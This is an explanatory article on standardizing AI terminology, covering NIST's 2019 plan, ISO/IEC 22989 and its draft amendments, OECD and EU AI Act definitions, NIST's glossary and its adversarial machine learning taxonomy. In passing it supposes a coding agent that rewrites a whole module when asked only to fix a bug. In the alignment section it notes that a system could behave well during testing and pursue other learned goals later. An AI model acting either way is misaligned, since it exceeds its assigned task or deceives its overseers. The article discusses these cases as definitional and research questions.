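# Standardizing AI concepts and terminology: NIST's 2019 priority and what followed

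## What NIST's 2019 plan asked for on AI vocabulary

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce. On 9 August 2019, it submitted *U.S. Leadership in AI*, a plan for how the federal government should take part in writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI). The plan lists nine areas of focus. The first is "concepts and terminology", meaning agreement on what the words of the field refer to.

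NIST reprinted an example from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that shows why standard definitions are useful. Suppose the law requires transparency in judicial decision-making, and a court uses software to help make decisions. Without a standard that defines "algorithmic transparency" and how to measure it, it is very hard to check objectively whether the software complies or does better than a rival product.

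### What a standard is and how one comes about

NIST took its definition of a standard from a vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under that definition, a standard is a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, and that is agreed by consensus and approved by a recognized body. NIST calls these "documentary" standards to distinguish them from physical measurement standards, such as a reference weight. Companies mostly follow them by choice, though agencies can cite them in regulations and purchasing contracts. In the United States, private organizations lead the writing of standards, and the federal government is one of many participants.

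ISO's procedure has six stages. First, national standards bodies vote on whether to take on a project. A simple majority of the responsible committee's participating members must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group then writes a series of working drafts, with its members acting as independent experts rather than representatives of their countries. The national bodies first comment and vote on a text at the third stage, when they receive a committee draft. Two wider ballots follow, and each requires approval from two-thirds of the participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The last stage is publication. Because consensus doesn't require unanimity, a definition can become the international one even if a country votes against it.

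### Why the government wanted a plan

The request came from the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859*, signed on 11 February 2019. Its main theme was American leadership in AI, for economic and security reasons. According to the order, the United States had to drive standards development so that new AI industries could form and existing industries could adopt the technology. The order also tied standards to public trust. It gave NIST 180 days to identify the government's priority needs, the standards bodies that agencies should join, and the opportunities and challenges for American leadership.

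The order contains no request for a vocabulary. Terminology became a priority while NIST was developing the plan. NIST collected 97 responses to a public request for information and held a workshop with more than 400 participants. More than 40 organizations then commented on a draft, according to *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*, NIST's news release accompanying the final version.

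### How much priority terminology had

Concepts and terminology come first on the plan's list, but this is weak evidence of their importance because the list is almost alphabetical: concepts and terminology, data, human interactions, metrics, networking, performance testing, safety, risk management and trustworthiness. Only safety and risk management are out of order.

The plan's table of existing work also treats terminology like almost every other area. It marks every area except trustworthiness as having standards both "available" and "being developed". Trustworthiness is marked only as "being developed". NIST used that label broadly, to include needed standards that nobody had yet started.

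An appendix clarifies what the two marks meant for terminology. The finished documents included a vocabulary for big data from SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI set up in 2017, and a taxonomy of driving automation from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. SC 42 was still drafting its general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. The Consumer Technology Association was writing two sets of AI definitions, one of them for health care, and the engineering association IEEE was developing terminology for AI medical devices. At least three bodies were therefore defining AI terms at the same time, two of them for medicine.

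The clearest evidence that NIST gave terminology priority is that it put terminology, along with data, metrics and performance testing, among the areas "more primed for standards development than others". It judged that safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness, "such as explainability or security", were still in their formative stages and needed more research first. (Explainability is, roughly, how far people can find out why an AI system produced a given output.) NIST expected common vocabularies to speed up innovation.

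The plan also gave agencies a list of desirable characteristics for AI standards. One was "harmonized and using clear language to define AI-related terms and concepts", with the aim of a uniform vocabulary. NIST left open who should write that vocabulary. It deliberately gave no standards body priority over the others, because federal policy lets each agency choose the standards that suit its needs.

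The plan's closest thing to a mechanism for standardizing vocabulary was a new post, the Standards Coordinator. NIST recommended that a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government, designate a coordinator to gather and share standards needs, strategies, roadmaps, terminology, use cases and best practices. The description did not give the coordinator authority to choose between two agencies' definitions of the same word.

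### Several definitions in one document

In the plan, NIST acknowledged that definitions of AI vary and adopted a working description for its own text. An appendix includes other definitions from the *American National Standard Dictionary of Information Technology* (ANSDIT) and the third working draft of ISO/IEC 22989.

An older chess program shows how much they differ. Its programmers wrote a formula that scores positions, giving points for things like a queen or a safe king. The computer searches ahead through the possible moves and plays the one that leads to the best score. The program doesn't learn, so it plays its thousandth game the same way it played its first.

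| Definition | What counts as AI | Does the chess program count? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's working description | Programs or devices that "can learn to solve complex problems, make predictions or undertake tasks" calling for human-like abilities such as planning | Unclear |
| ANSDIT, first sense | A branch of computer science | Not applicable: a program is not a field of study |
| ANSDIT, second sense | A device's capability to perform functions normally associated with human intelligence | Yes |
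| ISO/IEC 22989, third working draft | A system's capability to acquire, process and apply knowledge | Probably not |

NIST's description is grammatically ambiguous. If "can learn to" applies to all three verbs that follow, the description excludes a chess program that wins by brute search without learning. If it applies only to the first, the program may qualify as software that undertakes a task requiring human-like planning, though one could object that winning by brute search shows that chess does not require such planning. NIST's list of examples includes "advanced game-playing software", but this does not help much without a test for "advanced".

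The chess program easily qualifies under ANSDIT's second sense, since people associate chess with intelligence, and reasoning, learning and self-improvement are listed only as examples. The ISO/IEC draft suggests that it doesn't, because "acquire" is a condition and a note describes knowledge as acquired "through experience or education". A program that received its rules from programmers has had neither, unless being given rules counts as education.

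In its request for information, NIST also quoted a five-part definition from the defense authorization act for 2019. The second part covers software that solves tasks requiring human-like planning, whether or not it learns, so the chess program would probably qualify. The Trump administration's order defined artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI". That may have worked for tracking budgets, but readers must already know what AI is to understand it.

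This looseness does little harm in a planning document, and NIST had good reason to keep the scope broad when it asked the public for information. But it causes problems for later users. An agency that writes special rules for buying AI has to know whether they apply to the chess program, and the plan can be read either way.

Another weakness was that the ISO/IEC text was still a draft. In its comments on the draft plan, Farance Inc. objected that the document was not a standard and had not even passed its first round of voting and review. In ISO's terms it was a second-stage text, written by experts and not yet voted on by any national body. NIST still printed it in the final plan under the same label. SC 42 had replaced the draft's definition of an AI system by the time it published the standard in 2022.

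The appendix defines only "artificial intelligence" and "AI system", although the plan's stated purpose was to support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems. It does not define any of those three words, or explainability, safety or security. The plan is also inconsistent about which qualities make up trustworthiness. One passage lists seven, and another lists the same seven plus accountability. NIST's public draft of *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), dated 2 July, had privacy and robustness in the corresponding list and included a remark that there was "still much discussion" about which characteristics belonged. The final version omits both qualities from the list and drops the remark.

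### Too early or too late

Along with its ranking by readiness, NIST argued that standards work can start too early or too late. A standards body that starts too early writes before enough people understand the technology, so the standard fits badly and can hold back innovation. If it starts too late, established companies have already built infrastructure and market power around their own methods, and the standard is not accepted. NIST recommended regularly reviewing and updating standards to keep up with the technology.

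This reasoning applies better to a plug or a data format than to a definition, because standardizing a format too early can tie companies to a poor design. A definition doesn't require anyone to build anything in particular, and a committee can revise it later. But standards often refer to one another, so a poor definition of "AI system" changes the scope of every document that relies on it. Farance Inc. also warned that standards made in a hurry can quickly go out of date, which makes them of little use to an organization that plans three to five years ahead.

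Lateness probably does more damage to vocabulary, though for a different reason from the one NIST described. A late definition has to contend with statutes rather than incumbent manufacturers. Congress had put its five-part definition into law while SC 42 was still on working drafts, and no standards committee can amend an act of Congress. There is also less pressure to agree on terms. NIST observed in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), the international follow-up to the 2019 plan, that AI technologies often work without standardized interfaces, so standards have tended to trail behind the technology. People notice at once when two devices cannot connect, but two companies that mean different things by "robust" may find out only when they are in a dispute.

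There is a good case for defining basic terms early and revising the definitions often. The case is weaker for a word like "explainability", because researchers were still working out what explainability consisted of. An agreed definition could hide their disagreement, so NIST's warning about haste applies fully.

### What came of it

NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated 1 March 2022, describes how the government carried out the plan. By then, Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, held the coordinator's post, which still covered terminology. A federal interagency working group on AI standards had started in April 2021. In response to Tabassi's questionnaire, nearly all the agencies said AI was relevant to their work, but their direct participation in AI standards was minimal, in some cases for lack of resources. They named common language for contracts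 with AI vendors as one of their shared needs.

By this time Congress had addressed the gap in the plan's appendix. The defense authorization act for 2021 directed NIST to write a voluntary risk management framework for AI, and required that it "establish common definitions and characterizations for aspects of trustworthiness". The act named twelve such aspects, including explainability, interpretability, fairness and bias. The law now required NIST to define terms in an area it had considered only partly ready in 2019.

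NIST used research papers and workshops to seek agreement on key terms. The results it reported in March 2022 were modest. It described bias as a "key but insufficiently defined" part of trustworthiness and credited an August 2020 workshop with moving the field "closer to agreement" on a definition. The report contains no agreed definition of any of the twelve terms.

In its 2024 plan, NIST sorted topics into three tiers by four criteria: how widely people recognized the need for a standard, how much global involvement would help, how much timely delivery would matter, and whether the scientific groundwork existed. It applied these criteria qualitatively. "Terminology and taxonomy" comes first in the top tier, "urgently needed and ready for standardization", and the list is not alphabetical, as it was in 2019.

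NIST called the published ISO/IEC 22989 a "critical starting point" but wanted more clarity, especially on terms that had become important since SC 42 wrote it. Its examples were generative AI, fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and the openness of models. An amendment to the standard was already under way. NIST expected agreement on these terms to bring wide benefits quickly because so many other standards, policy debates and regulations depend on them.

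Of the areas that NIST had called formative in 2019, risk management and security were now in the top tier with terminology, because frameworks and technical work existed to build on. Explainability, also formative in 2019, was in the lowest tier, among topics that still required "significant foundational work". Researchers had proposed many explainability techniques but had not established how useful each one was for a given purpose.

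President Biden called for the 2024 plan in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. Even so, Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) issued a new edition of *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* for NIST that April, with only minor editorial updates.

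## ISO/IEC 22989: one agreed definition for each term

SC 42 published its general AI vocabulary in July 2022, three years after NIST printed definitions from the third working draft. Its full title is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022), but most people call it ISO/IEC 22989. It is probably the closest thing to the uniform vocabulary NIST asked for in 2019.

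ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 writes its own standards and also guides other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications, according to its *JTC 1 SC 42 Business Plan 2024* (2024). Those committees need a common set of terms, which ISO/IEC 22989 supplies.

### Contents and adoption

The definitions take up only about the first 16 pages. They fall into seven groups: AI in general, data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, natural language processing (software that handles human language) and computer vision. The first group has 35 entries, from "AI agent" to "task".

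About 40 pages of longer chapters follow, on topics that need more than a one-phrase definition. They cover the main kinds of machine learning, the roles of the people and organizations involved, and the life cycle of an AI system from inception to retirement. An annex maps that life cycle onto the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries. The document is free, although ISO sells most of its standards.

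The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC adopted the text unchanged. CEN approved the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), on 26 June 2023. The standards bodies of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, then had until December to make it a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Companies in those countries can still ignore the vocabulary. Japan adopted a translation, the Japanese Standards Association's *情報技術－人工知能－人工知能の概念及び用語* (2023), in August 2023.

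Other AI standards build on ISO/IEC 22989. For example, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* arranges testing techniques by that standard's life-cycle stages. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organizations manage AI, also relies on ISO/IEC 22989 for terms. Auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can end up using those terms without having chosen them.

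### How an entry works

An ISO definition is a phrase that can replace the term in a sentence. Entry 3.1.3 defines "artificial intelligence" as "research and development of mechanisms and applications of AI systems". The number 3.1.4 follows in brackets and refers to the entry for "AI system". The label "discipline" before the definition marks the sense in which it applies. According to a note below the definition, the research can take place in any number of fields, including the humanities.

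Replacing the term with its definition works in "she studies artificial intelligence" but fails in "this camera contains artificial intelligence", because a camera can't contain research and development. ISO/IEC acknowledge in the introduction that they define AI only as a discipline. The right term for what the camera contains is "AI system" or "AI component".

Some entries also cite a source. The definition of "automatic" comes from ISO/IEC 2382, an older general vocabulary, and a line underneath records that SC 42 changed "a process or equipment" to "a process or system".

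Many other entries refer to entry 3.1.4, which defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that produces outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations and decisions to serve "human-defined objectives". The system can use AI techniques to develop a model, which it then uses to perform tasks (note 1). AI systems vary in their level of automation (note 2).

Suppose a shopkeeper enters two years of ice cream sales into a spreadsheet, which fits a straight line to the figures and extends it to next month. The spreadsheet is an AI system under the definition because people engineered it, it produces a forecast, and the shopkeeper set the objective. The note doesn't exclude it, because the standard's definition of a model includes a mathematical representation of data, and a fitted line is one.

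A chatbot that answers customers' questions about refunds qualifies more obviously. It generates content, and the company that runs it has decided what it is for. But it fits the first note less well than the spreadsheet does, because it usually runs a model that a developer trained beforehand, whereas the spreadsheet develops its own. A reviewer of the Japanese translation objected in JSA's *コメントテンプレート* (2023), a sheet of comments, that an AI system runs a model and doesn't develop one, but the translators left the text as it was.

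The chess program that the 2019 working draft probably excluded now counts as AI, because it decides on moves in order to win, an objective set by its programmers. SC 42 dropped the requirement that a system acquire knowledge, which was the main thing that separated AI from other software. A thermostat arguably counts too, since it decides when to switch on the heating.

The note mentions AI techniques, but only as something a system "can" use. It also refers back to the entry for "artificial intelligence", which depends on "AI system", so using the note to decide which systems count as AI systems is circular.

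A vocabulary imposes no duties, so a definition broad enough to include a thermostat does no harm by itself, and each standard that uses the term can narrow its own scope. The definition also doesn't depend on a particular technique, which may be why it still fits systems that barely existed when SC 42 wrote it. But it offers little help to a purchasing officer who wants to know whether a product is "really" AI.

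### Autonomy and general AI

The standard defines "AI system" loosely but "autonomy" strictly. An autonomous system must be able to change its intended domain of use or its goal "without external intervention, control or oversight".

A robotaxi doesn't meet this condition. It drives itself, and newspapers call it autonomous, but the passenger chooses the destination and the operator decides which streets it serves. The car can't switch itself from carrying passengers to delivering parcels. Under ISO/IEC 22989 it is "automated", meaning it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. SC 42 kept to this usage in the chapter on applications, where the heading is "Automated vehicles".

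This makes "autonomous" hard to use as a marketing term and reserves it for systems that could act outside their operators' intentions. Software agents are harder to classify. A programmer may ask an agent to fix a bug, and the agent may decide to rewrite a whole module. The agent is still only automated if the rewrite is a step towards the goal it received, but it is autonomous if the rewrite counts as a new goal. The entry gives no rule for telling a step from a new goal.

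ISO/IEC treat "general AI", "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms, and define all three as an AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". They add in a note that people often use "AGI" in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform all the tasks a human can.

A good chatbot can translate a letter, write a program and explain a tax form, which most people would call a broad range of tasks, so it counts as general AI under the definition. Under the note, a single human task that the chatbot can't do is enough to rule it out. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can therefore both cite entry 3.1.14. The definition also gives no measure of "broad" or "satisfactory", so a contract that depends on AGI would need its own test.

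### The ISO, OECD and EU definitions compared

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The European Union used nearly the same words in Article 3(1) of its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk.

| Element | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | OECD (2023) | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "engineered system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
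| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| How outputs arise | No condition | The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same as the OECD |
| Outputs | Content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, as examples | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, as examples | Same as the OECD |
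| Effect | No condition | Outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same as the OECD |
| Independence | Varying levels of automation (in a note) | Varying levels of autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Change after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary in adaptiveness | The system "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

The definitions differ on objectives largely because of timing. When SC 42 published its standard, its definition, the OECD's 2019 original and the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act from 2021 all included "a given set of human-defined objectives". The OECD then dropped "human-defined", explaining that objectives can also be implicit in the training data or not fully known in advance, and the EU's legislators followed.

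The operator of a video site might set its recommendation software to maximize viewing time, and the software might learn to recommend more angry videos because they keep people watching. Nobody set "show angry videos" as an objective, but the software still counts under the ISO definition because somebody set viewing time as one. It is hard to think of a commercial system with no human objective behind it, so in practice the words "human-defined" exclude very little. Their weakness is that they leave more room than "explicit or implicit" for argument about behavior nobody asked for.

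Inference makes a bigger practical difference. A recital of the AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble) excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on the definition, issued in February 2025, give examples of software outside the Act, including a chess program much like the one above and a forecast that repeats the historical average. The shopkeeper's fitted line is nearer the boundary, because fitting a line to data is also an elementary form of machine learning.

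ISO definitions don't fit the Act's terms. ISO/IEC 22989 defines inference as reasoning by which "conclusions are derived from known premises", and a premise can be a rule. That is too broad for the Act, because the chess program infers in this sense. By autonomy, the Act means some degree of independence from human involvement, which a robotaxi has. The ISO definition is too narrow, since it would limit the Act to systems designed to be able to change their own goals or domain of use, and hardly any product on the market would qualify.

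### What this means for a company

If a software firm in Europe sells both the chess program and the refund chatbot and is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, it should treat both products as AI systems when it applies that standard. Under the AI Act, the chatbot is an AI system and the chess program probably isn't. The firm therefore needs to classify each product twice, and it must start the legal classification from the Act's wording, because following ISO/IEC 22989 is no defense if the Act's definition leads to a different result.

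For most products, the definitions overlap enough that working with both adds little effort. Confusion can arise when a document uses a shared word without naming its source. An engineer may write that a chatbot "has no autonomy", which is correct in the ISO sense, but a regulator could read this as a claim that the product falls outside the law. Role names cause similar trouble because ISO/IEC 22989 treats "AI producer" and "AI provider" as separate roles, whereas under the AI Act a company that develops a system and sells it under its own name is a "provider". The simplest remedy is to write "autonomy (ISO/IEC 22989)" or "provider (AI Act)" wherever the distinction matters.

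### Amendment 1 and generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after SC 42 published the standard, and generative AI soon became the field's most discussed subject. At its October 2023 meeting, SC 42 added an amendment of the standard to its program (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes*, 2024). In April 2024, it gave the project 36 months and set a target publication date of 26 October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). It also backed a request to make the amendment free.

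National bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), which has 17 new entries, from 25 August to 17 November 2025. It defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, "a wide range of tasks in one or more domains". It defines a "large language model" as one that encodes how natural language works, has a large number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and helps with a variety of language tasks. The draft gives no threshold for "large", which is sensible because models grow quickly.

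The draft defines "prompt" less successfully, as an input with overarching instructions "on how to process the input". If a user types "Translate this letter" and pastes in the letter, the definition suggests that only the instruction is the prompt and the letter is the input. Many people would call the whole message the prompt. The draft also mentions a "system prompt" and a "user prompt" elsewhere without defining either.

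The draft also has two consecutive entries for "transformer", the type of neural network behind most large language models. Entry 3.4.12 defines a transformer as any neural network that uses self-attention, a mechanism for weighing how strongly the parts of an input relate to one another, to model context in sequential data. Entry 3.4.13 is narrower. It requires both an encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a decoder, which produces output from it, as in the original 2017 design. Many chatbots run on models with only a decoder, which are transformers under the first entry but not the second. ISO can label different senses of a word, as it does with "discipline" for AI. The online text shows no labels here, though they may have been lost in conversion.

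The draft describes "AI alignment" in its chapter on societal impact but doesn't give it a numbered entry. It calls AI alignment the effort to ensure that the use and outcomes of AI systems are aligned with human values and expectations and with "human-centric objectives". This hardly works as a definition, because it uses "aligned" to explain "alignment" and doesn't specify whose values count when people disagree. "Safety alignment" is the part of AI alignment that consists of putting safeguards in the system and its use.

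The ISO description of alignment also differs from what many researchers mean by the term. In AI safety, alignment often concerns the goals a system has learned, since a system could behave well during testing and pursue something else later. The ISO description concerns use and outcomes, which an auditor can check more easily than hidden goals, but a system with a bad goal that hasn't yet affected its behavior would pass.

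It is unclear whether SC 42 met its October 2026 target. In May 2026, the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025) still showed the close of voting as the latest stage. The European version is listed for publication on 17 March 2027. ISO and CEN were processing the draft in parallel, so the international version may be late too. The published wording could differ from the draft.

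### Amendment 2 and the next review

SC 42 registered a second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 on 26 October 2025, and a parallel European project began that December. The amendment's subject isn't public. The project listing from the German standards institute DIN, *Information technology*, gives no scope, and the amendment's title is just "Amendment 2". The next day, SC 42 registered ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 2*, which changes a companion standard. SC 42 had also started the first amendments to both standards together, so the second amendments may share a subject too, but that is a guess.

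Health care is getting a separate vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989-2. SC 42 proposed it in April 2024, with Eric Sutherland of the OECD as editor, and registered the project that August. It will compete with the work of two other bodies that were already writing AI definitions for medicine in 2019.

ISO will review all of ISO/IEC 22989 in 2027. In *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 asked its experts to plan an internal review for 18 months before that. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Plenary* (2025) records a decision to revise ISO/IEC 2382, the source of SC 42's terms "automatic" and "inference", and to split it into 22 parts.

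### Is slow consensus worth it?

If SC 42 met its target, almost four years passed between the release of ChatGPT and an international standard definition of "generative AI". In the meantime, companies, regulators and journalists settled on their own meanings for "prompt" and "foundation model", and many of them won't change their usage now. The 12-page draft still has no entry for fine-tuning, red-teaming or model openness, although NIST said in 2024 that all three terms needed clarifying. The mismatch over "human-defined objectives" is another result of the delay. The OECD changed its definition in 2023, and almost two years later SC 42 circulated a draft that left its own definition unchanged.

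Still, the slow procedure gives people time to find mistakes. In the draft amendment, a note to "foundation model" refers readers to entry 3.3.20 for self-supervised learning, but that entry is "large language model". National bodies can catch such errors in a ballot, and they can ask for the text to distinguish the two transformers. Errors are much harder to remove once a text is final, as the Japanese reviewer found.

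Consensus also wins wider acceptance than a faster process could. Thirty-four European countries gave up the right to keep conflicting national standards, which they might not have done for a glossary written by one government or company. Other standards build on the text, so it also has to stay stable. If SC 42 rearranged the life-cycle stages every year, the testing specification based on them would have to be revised every year too.

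A slow process can still let in terms that don't last. The 2022 edition includes "cognitive computing", a label IBM once used heavily to market its Watson software, and defines it as AI systems that let people and machines "interact more naturally". Chatbots now fit that description, but hardly anyone uses the term for them.

The procedure works best for "AI system" and the life-cycle stages, because many other documents depend on these terms and a hasty change would disrupt them. It is a poor fit for "prompt", since few standards depend on that word and the ballots could not keep up with changes in its meaning. SC 42 could publish provisional definitions for such terms within months and hold a full vote only after usage had settled.

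## NIST's own glossaries and taxonomies

NIST staff can consult outside experts, write definitions and publish them online without an international ballot. They have done this with a general glossary, which often lists several meanings for a word, and with a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, which defines terms by their place in a classification.

### A glossary with room for five definitions

NIST published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 and an accompanying glossary two months later. Congress had asked for common definitions, but according to *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023), the glossary is meant to make people aware of the meanings already in use, "not to declare one specific meaning for identified terms."

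Work began in early 2022 with a database that linked every definition to a full citation. Students at Johns Hopkins University helped find terms. The team had defined about 150 terms by early May, and the list had grown to about 500 by the fall. After early feedback, the team gave each term space for up to five definitions, with columns for legal definitions, synonyms, related terms and notes.

The compilers looked first in existing glossaries, such as those in ISO standards and government reports, and then in research papers, technical books and software documentation. If they found nothing there, or wanted more, they searched the web and printed textbooks. When they couldn't find a written definition of a term, they sometimes used the definition of a similar term. They checked every definition for technical accuracy, but national bodies did not vote on them.

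The resulting glossary has 511 terms with definitions and a bibliography of 379 citations. Of those terms, 218 have at least two definitions and 293, more than half, have only one. The single-definition entries look much like those in ISO/IEC 22989, so a reader could easily think that countries had agreed on a definition that a small team picked.

NIST's *Glossary*, a spreadsheet, was still in beta in July 2026, more than three years after its release. NIST promises a final version "at a later date". It planned to add a visual display of how the terms relate.

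### What "accountability" can mean

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, wrote its own definition of "accountability" for a report on AI policy. A footnote in NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) describes NIST's entry as "substantially similar" to the one in a joint EU-US list of AI terms, which has separate meanings for systems and for governance. NTIA also compared guidance from the OECD before writing its definition.

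Suppose the refund chatbot promises a customer $500 that the company doesn't owe. What accountability requires of the company depends on the definition:

| Definition | What accountability is | What it asks of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU-US list, systems | Being able to trace systems or actions to one entity | Keep records showing whose chatbot sent the message |
| EU-US list, governance | An obligation to account for one's activities and accept responsibility for them | Explain the mistake, accept responsibility and disclose the results |
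| OECD guidance | An expectation that organizations ensure a system works properly and can demonstrate this | Show how it tested and supervised the chatbot |
| NTIA | A process of holding entities answerable for risks and harms | Answer to someone else, such as a court or regulator |

A company that kept perfect records but refused to take responsibility for what they show would be accountable in the systems sense, but not in the governance sense. The OECD also separates accountability from responsibility and liability, whereas the EU-US definition makes responsibility part of accountability.

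### Who gains from several definitions

The glossary is probably most useful to newcomers. For example, an engineer who hears a lawyer ask for "accountability" can use it to learn that the lawyer may want more than log files. However, the glossary does not indicate which definition to use.

A regulator can choose from the sourced definitions in the NIST glossary and see which groups might misread a rule. But a rule that defines a word only "as in the NIST glossary" could have as many as five meanings, so the regulator still has to pick one and defend the choice. ISO/IEC 22989 saves the regulator that work only if its definition suits the law.

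The method suits contract drafters worst. If a contract requires a vendor to "ensure accountability" and refers to a list of definitions, the vendor will naturally choose the one that is cheapest to meet. The drafter should instead choose a definition and copy it into the contract. The glossary is still useful beforehand because it shows the drafter that the word needs defining.

The evidence of actual use fits this picture. NTIA consulted the glossary but used it only for comparison. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office publishes a lexicon that also allows several senses per term, and it gives three for "agent":

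- in AI generally, a program that acts on behalf of a person or organization;
- in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the model that is learning;
- in work on large language models, a program that uses such a model for complex tasks involving planning and external tools.

A program that learns chess by playing against itself is an agent in the reinforcement learning sense, even if it acts on nobody's behalf. Labeling each sense with its context prevents most confusion, and readers would learn very little from a single definition broad enough to cover all three. The office cites NIST's computer security glossary for "agent", not the glossary made for the AI RMF. The citation is evidence that agencies reuse NIST's definitions, but only indirect support for *The Language of Trustworthy AI*.

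Compiling existing definitions also means repeating their mistakes. The Chief Digital and AI Office's definition of "artificial narrow intelligence", taken from a website, requires intelligence that "exceeds human capability" at a particular task. Spam filters are a standard example of narrow AI, but a mediocre one would not meet this definition.

### The joint EU-US list

The European Union and the United States tried to agree on definitions without going through a standards body. On 31 May 2023, experts working under their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy, released the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, which contains 65 terms.

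The experts chose terms by asking whether each was essential to a risk-based approach to AI and whether defining it would advance cooperation. They then sorted the terms into two groups. "Foundational" terms were relevant to both sides and defined by both. "Pending" terms had definitions that could not be changed, at least for the time being, because of legislation or other official processes. The experts moved these to an annex and left them undefined.

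The rule deferred to legislators, but it limited the list's value. EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act in May 2023, so the rule excluded terms whose definitions would soon have legal force. The experts also said they weren't aiming for complete harmonization, since the two legal systems might need different definitions.

For each foundational term, a table sets an EU definition beside a US one and then gives the agreed text. Sometimes agreement was easy. Both sides took "profiling" word for word from the EU's data protection law, and the agreed definition of "model training" comes from a draft of ISO/IEC 22989. In other cases the experts combined two definitions. The EU definition of "adversarial machine learning" described a kind of input, while the US one described a field of study. The agreed text starts with the field and ends with the input, so it can't replace the term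 in a sentence.

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's joint definition of "autonomy" differs greatly from the international one in ISO/IEC 22989. The Council adopted wording from a U.S. Defense Department source, under which an autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A robotaxi that steers around a fallen tree is therefore autonomous under the Council's definition but only automated under ISO/IEC 22989.

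The two sides issued a second edition of the list in April 2024, at the Council's last ministerial meeting under President Biden. It is unclear whether anyone has worked on it since. The list had some influence within the US government, and NTIA's report described the list's definition of accountability as the closest to NTIA's own.

### Defining terms by classification

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. NIST's vocabulary for the field is a taxonomy, in which a term's definition depends largely on its position relative to other terms.

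For example, suppose a taxonomy sorts vehicles by number of wheels and source of power. A bicycle is then a two-wheeled vehicle powered by its rider, and a motorcycle is a two-wheeled vehicle powered by an engine. The reader learns what each word means and how the two differ. An electric bicycle uses both a rider and a motor, so the scheme needs a new category for it.

NIST published the taxonomy's first full edition in January 2024 and a second in March 2025, both in its AI 100-2 series. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), under a new number, SP 2400-102. Its five authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK's AI Security Institute. Comments are due by 18 December.

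The draft sorts attacks by type of machine-learning method, stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. A separate glossary covers key security terms. In a bulletin announcing the draft, NIST (2026) said it focuses on attacks on "agentic" systems, which act with some independence, and on ways to limit the damage. The draft has one index for attacks in general and a new one for attacks on agentic systems, so people can cite an individual entry rather than the whole document.

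The taxonomy is useful for a security team because two companies that report incidents under the same entry have at least agreed on the kind of method, the stage and the attacker's aim. With a list of alternative definitions, they could use the same word for different events. The taxonomy also keeps up with the technology better than an ISO standard, with two editions and a new draft in less than three years.

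NIST revises the taxonomy frequently, and a new category can change what the neighboring ones cover, so people who cite the taxonomy should name the edition. The Chief Digital and AI Office does this. It takes many of its security terms from the January 2024 edition, as well as the general term "convolutional neural network", a type of model often used to analyze images.

The method depends on having clear questions to sort by. Attacks can usually be sorted by the stage of a system's life at which they happen, and Vassilev and colleagues could draw on an established research literature. Accountability has no such clear questions, because someone would first have to decide whether to sort its meanings by who owes an explanation, who can demand one or what happens if nobody gives one, and people disagree about these things.

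### Zero drafts

In 2025 NIST began a "zero drafts" project to speed up formal standards. NIST writes a preliminary text with public input and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. This could shorten the early stages of the ISO process while keeping the national votes. The first outlines, also from 2025, covered testing and documentation. It is unclear whether the project has produced a text on concepts and terminology.

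### From "AI" to "SI"

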